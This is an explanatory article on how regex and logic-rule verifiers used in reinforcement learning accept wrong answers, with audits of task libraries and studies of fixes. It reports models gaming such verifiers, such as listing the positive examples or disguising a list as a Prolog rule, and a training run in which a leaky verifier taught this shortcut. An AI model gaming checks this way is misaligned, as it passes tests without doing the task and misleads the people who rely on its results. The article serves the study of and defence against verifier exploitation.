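# How regular expressions can pass an automatic check without solving the task

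## How a program grades a regular expression

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, which are sequences of characters. Programmers use regexes to search text and to check input, such as whether the contents of a web form field look like a postcode. Language models write regexes too. A program can grade a regex by running it on strings for which the right answer is known and checking whether each yes or no result is correct.

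The difficulty is that an expression can give the right answer on every one of those strings and still describe the wrong set.

### Patterns and the sets they describe

Most characters in a regex stand for themselves and are called literals, so the pattern `AB12` matches only the string AB12. Square brackets form a class, which matches one character out of several: `[A-Z]` matches any single capital letter and `[0-9]` any single digit. A dot matches any character except a line break, according to *re — Regular expression operations*, the manual page for Python's regex module. A vertical bar means "or", so `cat|dog` matches either cat or dog. A repetition sign comes after what it repeats, so `[0-9]{4}` means exactly four digits. A plus sign means one or more, and a star means zero or more. Two patterns side by side match a string of the first kind followed directly by a string of the second.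 Parentheses group part of a pattern so that a repetition sign can apply to all of it.

The language of a regex is the set of all strings it accepts. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) write L(r) for the language of a regex r. The language of `cat|dog` has two members. The language of `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`, which accepts two capital letters followed by four digits, has 26 × 26 × 10,000 = 6,760,000 members. The language of `[A-Z]+` is infinite because a run of capitals can be any length.

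Two regular expressions can be written differently and still accept exactly the same strings, as `[A-Z][A-Z]` and `[A-Z]{2}` do. A grader that compared the text of an answer with the text of a model solution would therefore reject many correct answers. It can avoid this problem by running the expression on test strings instead.

### From test strings to a reward

A verifier is a program that grades a model's answer and returns a number, called the reward. A verifier for regexes has a list of positive strings, which a correct regex must accept, and a list of negative strings, which it must reject. Suppose the task is to write a regex for "two capital letters followed by four digits". The positives are AB1234, QZ0071 and KT9090. The negatives are AB12, which has too few digits, ab1234, which has lowercase letters, and 123456, which has no letters.

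The verifier extracts the expression from the model's answer and compiles it into a form that the matching software can run. An expression with a syntax error fails at this point. The verifier then tries the expression on each of the six strings and compares the result with the string's label. It requires a full match, which means the whole string has to fit the pattern. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks for training language models, includes a task with this kind of scoring.

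There are two common ways to turn the six verdicts into one reward. The first gives the fraction of strings that the expression classifies correctly. For example, `[A-Z]+[0-9]+` gets 5/6 because it accepts all three positives but also wrongly accepts AB12. The pattern `.*`, which accepts all six strings, gets 3/6, as does an expression that accepts nothing. The second gives 1 if the expression classifies all six strings correctly and 0 otherwise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many training systems use such all-or-nothing rewards to make the verifier harder to exploit. This rule gives `.*` 0, but it still gives 1 to a wrong expression that gets all six strings right.

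A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier scores as correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the false-positive rate as the probability that the verifier gives a reward of 1 when the designer's intended reward is 0. "False positive" refers here to the verifier's result for the whole expression, not to whether the expression matches a particular string. An expression that wrongly rejects millions of valid order numbers is therefore still a false positive if it passes the test.

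If the labels are right and the matching software behaves as the task assumes, a regex with the intended language passes every test, so the verifier can err only by accepting a wrong regex. Gupta and Joshi find that tests for ordinary computer programs also err toward acceptance. In one study they cover, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of a model's sampled programs that a longer list of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer list also had faults.

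### Four expressions with the same score

Here are four answers to the order-number task, with a name for each:

- correct: `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`
- overgeneral: `[A-Z].{5}`
- enumeration: `AB1234|QZ0071|KT9090`
- nested: `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}`

| String | Intended | Correct | Overgeneral | Enumeration | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB1234 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| QZ0071 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
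| KT9090 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| AB12 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| ab1234 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 123456 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Score | | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

The overgeneral pattern matches one capital letter followed by any five characters, so it accepts A!!!!!. If strings may contain only the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, the pattern matches about 201 billion strings, and roughly one in 30,000 of them is a valid order number. It passes because checking only the length and first character happens to be enough to reject all three negatives. AB12 is too short, and the other two do not begin with a capital.

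The enumeration joins the positive strings with "or". It rejects all 6,759,997 valid order numbers outside the test, including CD5678. No pattern that accepts every positive string can match fewer strings. To write the enumeration, a model has to see the positive strings in its prompt, as it normally does when the task is to infer a rule from examples. A model that gets only a description in words cannot copy the strings, but it can still write an overgeneral pattern.

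The nested expression matches one or more groups of one or more capitals, followed by four digits. It accepts every valid order number, but also A1234 and ABC1234. It can also be very slow, because some matching software tries every way of dividing a long run of capitals between the two plus signs before rejecting a string. No test string contains more than two capitals, so the test doesn't reveal this slowness. The designer has to decide whether slowness alone should make an answer wrong, since, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the intended reward is itself a choice.

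### Why a finite test leaves infinitely many wrong languages

A language passes the test exactly when it contains the three positives and leaves out the three negatives. Whether it contains any other string does not affect the score. For example, `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}|x{7}` is the correct expression with an added alternative that matches xxxxxxx, an untested string that does not belong. This expression has the wrong language but scores 6/6, as do the versions with `x{8}`, `x{9}` and every higher number. If a tester adds xxxxxxx to the negatives, the first expression fails but the others still pass. The same construction works against any finite test, because every run of x's longer than the longest test string gives another wrong language that passes.

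Limiting the length of the strings makes the number of candidate languages finite, but it is still enormous. There are about 743 billion strings of up to six printable characters. The test specifies whether six of them should match. Each of the others may or may not match, so each one doubles the number of candidate languages. Every candidate has a regex, even if it is just a very long list of strings, and one candidate is the intended language.

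This count overstates the practical problem, since nobody expects a model to answer with a row of x's. The problem is serious only if the expressions that pass include wrong ones that a model might plausibly write. Liu and colleagues observe that many expressions can fit a small set of labelled strings, and that an expression that fits them may fail on other strings. The overgeneral pattern is one example. It is shorter than the correct answer, and a model could easily write it by accident.

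### What training does with the reward

A false positive in a one-off examination produces one wrong mark, but in training it can change what the model writes next. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores these answers instead of a person or a learned judge. Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced the term in *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, where a verification function, or verifier, replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods. The training program draws several answers to one prompt from the policy, has the verifier score each, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and those like the low-scoring ones less probable, then draws again from the changed policy.

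A widespread version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight expressions for the order-number task, and only the correct one and the enumeration pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Both passing answers get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures get −0.58. If only the enumeration passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so the group does not change the policy, even when seven are enumerations.

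*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, proves that under mild assumptions training settles at a higher probability of earning reward 1 than the starting model had. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, because the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a policy's answers and half of those are wrong, which leaves 30% correct. After more training, it accepts 80%, but 70% of those are wrong. Reward has risen by a third, while correct answers have dropped to 24%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced an extreme case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained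 a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

That result shows that such a collapse can happen, but it doesn't show that such collapses are common. The model had only half a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained it before the reinforcement learning on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were wrong but would pass the verifier. The starting mixture matters a lot. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell from the start when 50% of the accepted answers were initially wrong. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose along with reward when only 10% were.

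The kind of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer that a policy can learn to produce. Random errors do little harm in some experiments. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger word "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not learn to rely on a trigger that worked only half the time. Systematic errors can also be harmless. A study of leaky program tests found that they inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but left accuracy on fresh problems almost unchanged.

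A regex verifier is one of the riskier kinds of verifier. Its errors are systematic because it gives the same expression the same score each time it tests it on the same strings. When the prompt includes the strings that the expression should match, a policy can write an expression that lists them by doing little more than copying. How often a policy drifts towards such answers depends on how often it writes them initially and on what other passing answers it can write.

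The reward record does not show when this happens. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. All four expressions for the order number receive a reward of 1. A person can tell them apart at once, but only by knowing what an order number should look like, which the six strings do not determine.

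## Overgeneral patterns in Reasoning Core's regex induction task

The six test strings for the order number were chosen by hand. A training environment needs thousands of tests, so a program has to choose the strings, and which wrong patterns can pass depends on how it chooses the negatives. One example is regex_induction, a task in Reasoning Core, the collection of generated reasoning tasks mentioned above. In this task, which Lacombe and colleagues described in September 2025, a model has to infer a regex from examples.

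The generator creates a hidden reference regex by applying weighted random rules that combine character classes, repetition signs, alternatives and ready-made classes such as `\d`, which matches a digit. It produces the positives by generating strings that match the reference. For the negatives, it generates strings from other random regexes and discards any string that matches the reference. The prompt contains both lists.

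The scorer tests the model's answer only on the strings in the prompt. It rewards an answer that classifies all of them correctly. It applies a length penalty, which favours shorter expressions, only when accuracy is 100%. Lacombe and colleagues describe this rule in words but give no formula, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

### What the printed example lets through

The paper prints one instance of the task, with the reference regex `(([9-a])+?)`. The class `[9-a]` covers the 41 characters from 9 to a in ASCII order: the digit 9, the 26 capitals, the letter a, and 13 symbols such as the colon, the question mark and the backslash. The question mark after the plus sign makes the matcher try short matches first, but neither it nor the parentheses change the result when the whole string must match. The reference therefore matches the same strings as `[9-a]+`, which accepts any string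 of one or more of the 41 characters.

The positives are `Q\X`, `G`, `IU`, `UG`, `RUYU`, `Y`, `H` and `BUE`. The negatives include `n8`, a single space, `7Ts`, `o`, `Í9.`, a full stop, and a string that ends in `7^`.

The answer `.*[A-Z]` accepts any string that ends in a capital letter. All eight positives end in a capital and none of these negatives does, so the pattern classifies all fifteen strings correctly. But unlike the reference, it accepts `hello Z` and `7Z` and rejects `99` and `a`. If the length penalty counts characters, this wrong answer scores higher than the reference as printed, because it has seven characters and the reference has eleven.

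The reference is longer than it needs to be, since `[9-a]+` describes the same language in six characters. However, exactly 186 patterns of the form `[x-y]+`, where x and y are single characters that need no escaping, classify the fifteen strings correctly. They include `[8-m]+`, `[A-_]+` and `[B-^]+`. No length penalty can separate these patterns because all 186 have six characters, yet 185 of them describe the wrong language.

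The positives are partly the cause, because they contain only 11 of the 41 characters in the class, and neither 9 nor a. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about these strings would have no reason to choose 9 and a as the ends of the range.

Whether `.*[A-Z]` deserves its reward depends on the purpose of the task. The prompt's instruction is to return a regex that matches all the positives and none of the negatives, and `.*[A-Z]` does that on the strings above, so by that standard the scorer is correct. But Lacombe and colleagues present regex induction as a test of basic pattern recognition, and a model can pass it by noticing the last letter. They tested GPT-5 on the collection with 200 samples per task at each of two difficulty levels. Its average reward on this task measured how well it separated the strings, not how often it found the hidden regex.

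### Negatives from unrelated patterns and negatives one edit away

A string from an unrelated regex usually differs from the positives in several ways at once, such as length, first character and kind of character, so a pattern that checks any one of these will reject it. If the order-number task used `n8`, `7Ts`, `o`, `Í9.` and a full stop as its negatives, the pattern `.{6}`, which accepts any six characters, would pass. It accepts about 735 billion strings of printable characters, and only about one in 109,000 of them is a valid order number.

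The overgeneral pattern from the first example, `[A-Z].{5}`, is a little stricter and therefore harder to catch. A negative exposes it only if the string has six characters, begins with a capital and is not an order number. If a generator picked a length from one to ten at random and filled the string with random printable characters, about 2.7% of its strings would expose the pattern. The pattern would pass a check with ten such negatives 76% of the time.

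A near-miss negative differs from a positive by one replaced, removed or added character. Replacing one character of AB1234 with another printable character gives 564 strings. The generator has to discard the 86 that are still valid order numbers, such as AB1235. `[A-Z].{5}` wrongly accepts 409 of the remaining 478, so it fails on a randomly chosen negative of this kind 86% of the time.

The table shows whether each of the four expressions for the order number accepts or rejects one unrelated negative and three near misses. The correct verdict is "reject" in every row.

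| String | Difference from AB1234 | Correct | Overgeneral | Enumeration | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7Ts | unrelated | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| AB12x4 | one digit replaced | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| A1234 | one letter removed | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| ABC1234 | one letter added | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Whether a negative can catch an error depends on the type of edit used to make it. The nested expression `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}` wrongly allows any number of letters from one up, but the only six-character strings it accepts are valid order numbers. Catching the error therefore requires an edit that changes the string's length. A generator that only replaced characters would miss it however many negatives it made.

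The enumeration accepts only the three positives, so it passes every row and would pass any other negative too. Only a positive that the model has not seen can show that it is wrong. Negatives cannot rule out any answer that is too narrow. In Reasoning Core's printed example, this applies to 39 of the 185 wrong ranges, which accept only strings that the reference also accepts.

Near misses can also fail to expose a pattern that is slightly too wide. The range `[8-a]+` differs from the reference only in also accepting the character 8. There are 54 printable characters outside the reference class, so a generator that puts one of them at random into a positive has a 1 in 54 chance of picking 8. None of these edits expose a pattern with an added alternative far from the positives, such as the row of seven x's in the earlier example.

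Still, near misses would be an easy improvement. Reasoning Core's generator already checks each candidate negative against the reference and discards accidental matches, and the same check works for edited strings. Changing `IU` to `iU` would be enough to rule out `.*[A-Z]`, which matches `iU` even though the reference allows no lowercase letter except `a`.

### What happened to the task in 2026

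In March 2026 Lacombe and colleagues published a second paper on Reasoning Core, which then had 28 families of tasks, still including regex_induction. The description of the task's scoring had changed slightly and now included rewards for match and reject rates as well as conciseness, which suggests partial credit for an answer that classifies only some strings correctly. The paper reports no reinforcement learning on any task. According to its limitations section, small training runs would not be representative, and subtle bugs might remain in the generators despite several rounds of checks.

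By August 2026 the collection had 50 generators, and regex_induction was no longer among them. Lacombe and colleagues list two regex tasks. In regex_following, which dates from the first version, the model receives a regex and returns a string that matches it. In regex_reasoning, a newer task, the model decides whether two regexes match exactly the same strings or whether one matches every string the other does, or it finds a shortest string that only one of them matches. The program computes the right answer by converting the regexes into finite-state machines, which let it compare the full sets of matching strings exactly.

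In both tasks the model now reads regexes instead of writing them. This removes the problem of overgeneral answers, because checking one string against a known regex is a complete test. The designers also narrowed regex_following to give each question a single answer. The 2025 paper gives the example `\.?T?+`, which matches an optional full stop followed by an optional T, and the model could return any match. The 2026 version requires the shortest nonempty match and breaks ties by character code order. The full stop and T are both one character long, but the full stop has the lower character code, so it is now the only right answer.

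The August paper gives no reason for dropping regex_induction, but its general design rules suggest one. The collection had shifted towards supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a stored answer, and for this Lacombe and colleagues prefer short answers in one fixed form. A random expression like `(([9-a])+?)` makes a poor target because the strings in the prompt don't determine its language, let alone its redundant parentheses.

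The August collection includes two other tasks that require inferring a rule, and both have a safeguard that regex_induction lacked. For number sequences, the generator searches for a formula that is uniquely the simplest one consistent with the visible numbers. For short text-processing programs, it picks examples that rule out simpler wrong programs, then confirms the remaining program on further cases. A similar procedure could have fixed regex induction, although the number of possible expressions might have made the search require a lot of computation.

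The group first reported reinforcement learning on the collection in the August paper, using a three-billion-parameter model and a single random seed. By then regex_induction was no longer in the collection, so none of the three papers shows whether training on that task would have pushed a model towards patterns like `.*[A-Z]`.

### An audit of other training libraries

Overgeneral patterns pass regex_induction even though its scorer works as described. In other environments, the scorer itself is broken. Lacombe and colleagues looked for such faults in their own tasks and in two libraries by other groups: SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles, and Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 generated tasks for reinforcement learning.

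The audit had two parts. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 examined the source code, prompts, stored answers and scorers. In the second, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered sample questions at the two lowest difficulty levels. Easy questions were useful because when a capable model fails one, the task is often faulty. Whenever Haiku received less than the full reward, a stronger Claude model and then a person decided whether the answer or the task was at fault. The team reproduced every confirmed fault by hand, reduced it to a minimal example, and added a test for it.

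The second part is much better at finding correct answers that a scorer rejects than wrong answers that it accepts. A scorer that approves everything always gives the full reward, so it never triggers a review. Finding such a scorer requires reading the code or submitting answers known to be wrong.

The audit confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators, all under default settings. The clearest case of a scorer accepting wrong answers is game_of_life_halting, a Reasoning Gym task whose answer is either "True" or "False". The scorer converts both the model's answer and the stored answer to Python Booleans before comparing them. Python converts any nonempty text to true, including the word "False", so every nonempty answer earns full credit.

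A Reasoning Gym task on integrals has a subtler fault. In one branch of the generator, the stored answer can be an integral that the software failed to solve. The scorer differentiates an answer and compares the result with the original function. Differentiating an unsolved integral gives back the function inside it, so an answer that only restates the question passes. A regex that lists its positive strings similarly passes by repeating material from the prompt.

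Most of the other defects put wrong answers into the data. SynLogic's generator for futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, fills in the grid and then chooses each sign at random. The default is four signs, so only one in 16 stored solutions should satisfy them all. A scorer that relies on a wrong stored solution can reject a correct answer and reward an incorrect one.

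These counts need some caution. Lacombe and colleagues say that their audit of the other libraries was neither independent nor blinded, and that it does not establish a ranking of quality. They had repeatedly corrected their own collection during development but examined the others only afterwards. They also had an interest in the result, because the same paper compares all of them as training data. The individual faults are easier to trust than the totals, because anyone can check them in the code.

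An audit of this kind might not have flagged regex_induction, because it counts a task as defective when the prompt, the stored answer and the scorer disagree, and in regex_induction they agree. The paper's separate checklist for designers is more relevant, since it includes checking whether a task has a unique answer. It also includes testing scorers with small adversarial changes to correct answers. The automatic check built into each Reasoning Core generator is weaker. Among other things, it confirms that the scorer gives full credit to the stored answer and does not accept every unrelated answer. Like unrelated negative strings, unrelated answers are a weak test because they are so far from correct that even a sloppy scorer can reject them.

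### Adding audits to training

When designers can't repair a verifier, they can add a second source of information about correctness. Moya and colleagues tested this in September 2026, in the experiment described earlier, where the verifier checked only the last two digits of a sequence and ordinary GRPO training left 2.2% of answers correct. They repeated the training with audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct. At the end of training, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when only a quarter were audited.

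The simplest use of an audit would be to push down the probability of the answers it exposes. The trouble is that correct and incorrect answers share the same model parameters, so this can make correct answers rarer as well. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, it initially did so. Their correction removes the part of the push that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let h be the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. The correction added to the usual training step is

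correction = −λ × (h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) × g),

where λ sets its strength. The second term inside the outer brackets is the part of h that points along g. With that part gone, a very small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or false positives, so any probability that the false positives lose goes to correct answers.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that audits cover all the errors the policy makes and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward. It does not cover the experiment's success with only a quarter of the answers audited. The task probably helped, since the obvious way to cheat was to copy the misleading hint in the prompt, so an audit of one copied hint provides information about all the others. Errors in regexes are more varied, and an audit that exposes `.*[A-Z]` may do little to discourage `[8-m]+`.

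Generated regex tasks should be easy to audit, because the generator already has the reference regex. In the printed Reasoning Core example, an audit against that reference would correctly mark `.*[A-Z]` as wrong. It would also mark 185 of the 186 six-character ranges as wrong, even though a model can't tell from the fifteen strings which one is right. Better feedback can't fix this, so the generator would first have to choose strings that narrow down the answer.

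## Models that list the examples instead of finding the rule

A model that sees the positive strings AB1234, QZ0071 and KT9090 can join them with "or" and get the reward. This matters for training only if models do answer this way and the reward makes them do it more often. The best evidence comes from a related task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, where Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of toy trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logic rule that explained the labels. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a general rule.

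### The train task

The trains come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of generated logic tasks described in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). The generator picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a red car". It then builds random trains from cars with various colours, lengths and wall types, and labels each train by applying the rule. The benchmark has 20 levels in four tiers (basic, easy, medium and hard). Higher levels have more trains, more properties and longer rules.

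The task uses Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The prompt requires a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.` that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one, preferably the shortest one.

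One rule can be written in many ways, so a verifier usually runs the answer on the trains in the prompt and compares the results with the labels. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. A regex verifier that runs an expression only on the strings in the prompt works the same way.

### Plain lists and disguised lists

On one task, GPT-5 mini answered `eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).` and so on up to train9. These are facts about individual trains, with no rule. They still pass an extensional check because Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so every train missing from the list counts as not eastbound. A plain list breaks the required format, so a simple format check would catch it.

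On the next task, GPT-5 wrote a list that such a check would miss:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

The semicolon means "or". Each car belongs to one train, so naming the car identifies the train. The answer has the required form and uses only permitted vocabulary, but it doesn't describe what eastbound trains have in common.

Helff and colleagues find the disguised list especially worrying because it suggests that training may reward hiding a shortcut as well as using one. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires a rule with a head and a body, and a model that can only produce a list may just be fitting the list into that form. The researchers saw only GPT-5's answers, not its reasoning, so they could not tell which explanation is right.

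The experiment's published test code, from the account lukashelff, contains another shortcut: `eastbound(T) :- \+ westbound(T).` Here `\+` means "not", so the rule classifies a train as eastbound if it is not westbound. The rule does not name specific trains, but it uses the labels to get the answer. The paper does not report this shortcut among the patterns that models produced.

### The renaming test

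Helff and colleagues check each answer twice to tell whether it states a rule or just lists the examples. The checker runs the answer on the original trains, then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour, length and other properties. They call the method isomorphic perturbation testing because the copy has the same logical structure as the original.

In the small example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, and the rule about red cars still gives the right labels. The fact `eastbound(train0)` now refers to a train that doesn't exist, so t1 no longer counts as eastbound and the answer fails. An answer that passes on the original trains but fails on the renamed ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

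Renaming alone would not catch "eastbound if not westbound", since that rule contains no names. According to the comments in the test code, the checker catches it because the copy leaves "westbound" undefined. Prolog then cannot derive that any train is westbound, so the rule classifies every train as eastbound.

Passing the renaming test does not show that a model found the hidden rule. "The train has a car that is not blue" separates the two trains in the small example just as well, and renaming does not affect it. A model could also write out every property of each eastbound train and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass because it contains no names to change, but it would generalise hardly better than a list of names.

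### Which models listed trains

Each model answered 1,000 tasks once, 250 in each tier. The table gives the number of answers that passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 |
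| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B, 8B and 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Effort here means how much computation a model may use to reason before it answers. The paper's text gives 84 instead of 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort. Helff and colleagues classify the models in the last two rows as not trained by RLVR and the rest as trained by it.

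Counting the lists as correct would have put GPT-5 nano ahead of GPT-5. Under the renaming test, GPT-5 nano solved 47% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 82%. With lists counted, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 84%, while GPT-5 would have stayed at 82%. On the hard tier alone, GPT-5 nano's score would have risen from 3% to about 77%.

Of the 500 lists, 459 appear on medium and hard tasks. Helff and colleagues interpret listing as a fallback for when a model cannot find the rule. The counts fit that interpretation, but some models fail without listing. On the hard tier, nano listed trains in about three quarters of the tasks it did not solve, and GPT-5 mini at high effort did so in about 42%. GPT-5 listed trains in only one of the 125 hard tasks it failed, and GPT-4o never did, though it solved just 1% of the hard tasks. Failure therefore cannot be the only cause, and Helff and colleagues argue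 that RLVR is what leads some models to list when they cannot find the rule.

### Training the same model with two verifiers

To test this directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with seven billion parameters, on SLR-Bench tasks. They used the standard Olmo 3 reinforcement learning setup and changed only the verifier. One copy received its reward from the extensional verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the objects. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the researchers tracked the scores from both verifiers in both runs.

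With the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until around step 250, then diverged sharply as the extensional reward kept climbing and the score under renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. If every passing answer earns the full 10 points, about 35% of the answers were passing only because the verifier accepted lists. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

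The GRPO formula from the first section helps explain why listing could spread on hard tasks. A list that is the only passing answer out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy task where six answers contain a good rule, one contains a list and one fails, the list gets only +0.38. Lists are therefore reinforced most on tasks where the model finds no good rule. Once all eight answers to a task are lists, the model can no longer learn anything about the real rule from that task. This would fit the way the score under renaming levels off, although the paper does not test this explanation.

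The experiment shows that an extensional reward can teach a model to list examples, at least for this model and this task. Helff and colleagues describe one run per verifier, so chance differences between runs could have affected the timing and size of the gap. They also note that a larger model might behave differently. Because the gap measures only dependence on names, lists that identify examples by description could have become more common in either run without affecting it.

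### Whether RLVR explains the lists in other models

The comparison between released models is much weaker evidence than the training run. Helff and colleagues mark the training methods of all the OpenAI models in their table as presumed, because OpenAI has not disclosed them. Their guess is plausible for an older model such as GPT-4 Turbo.

A more serious problem is that Helff and colleagues class the Ministral models as reasoning models trained without RLVR. Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes training the reasoning versions with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning tasks. It does not use the phrase "verifiable rewards", but questions with known answers are the usual material for RLVR. If those are the versions in the comparison, they belong with the RLVR-trained models, and the absence of listing in their results is evidence against a simple link between RLVR and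 listing.

Evidence from the OLMo models, whose training is openly documented, is mixed. OLMo-3 32B and 7B went through RLVR and never listed the examples. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, listed them 13 times. Helff and colleagues conclude that continued optimisation brings out the shortcut. That is possible, but the evidence is a single pair of models with a small difference between them. The longer-trained model also solved fewer basic tasks, 81% against 99%, so its tendency to list was not the only thing that had changed.

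A larger table from the same research group, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, covers 56 models and settings. Thirty of them produced no lists, including capable reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, which are of a type that developers commonly train with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Gemini 3 Flash preview solved about 81% of the tasks and never listed. OpenAI models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS series, produced 1,111 of the 1,143 lists in the table. OpenAI's o3 Mini produced 140 of these, while its newer GPT-5.4 Mini produced none.

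This pattern suggests that the details of training matter more than whether it included RLVR. Some training collections may contain tasks that reward listing the examples while other collections don't, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

The leaderboard also shows that more reasoning effort doesn't always produce more lists. It did for GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 nano listed the examples 70, 368 and 325 times at low, medium and high effort, and GPT-OSS 120B did so 4, 57 and 11 times. With more time, a model may find either the shortcut or the rule. Small counts are weak evidence either way. A model that lists the examples in 0.3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of producing no lists in 1,000 answers, so GPT-5's four lists barely distinguish it from the models with none.

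A leaky verifier does not always teach a shortcut. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of leaky program tests mentioned earlier, Zhang (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short Python exercises for 400 steps. In the main comparison, five runs used the exercises' original tests as the reward and five used much longer lists of tests. With the weaker original tests, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong was already at its long-run level in the first steps, then stayed flat in two models and fell in the third. Training for twice as long did not increase it. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that the reward probably selected existing errors rather than teaching a new trick.

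The two results may differ because one shortcut applies more widely than the other. A bug that lets a program pass the weak tests for one exercise is unlikely to help with the next, whereas listing the eastbound trains works on every train task. Rewarding a list on one task can therefore reinforce a strategy that also earns rewards on the others. This remains a conjecture, because the models, tasks and training setups also differ. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the Olmo experiment.

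### What a list looks like in a regex

Listing was probably easy to learn because it works whenever the prompt shows the positive strings, which regex tasks also do. In Reasoning Core's printed example, `Q\\X|G|IU|UG|RUYU|Y|H|BUE` classifies all fifteen strings correctly. It copies the positive strings unchanged, except for a second backslash that makes the first one literal. A format check can't catch this, because a list of alternatives is an ordinary regex.

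Nobody appears to have measured how often models write regexes that list the examples, or whether reinforcement learning makes this more common. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who had models infer regexes from labelled strings without training them. They noticed that models often fitted the examples with long, overly specific expressions, especially when they had seen only a few strings. This happened less as the examples became more numerous and varied. Liu and colleagues didn't report how often it happened or how many of the expressions were outright lists. Their experiment counted an expression as correct only if it matched exactly the right set of strings, so a list that merely fitted the examples failed.

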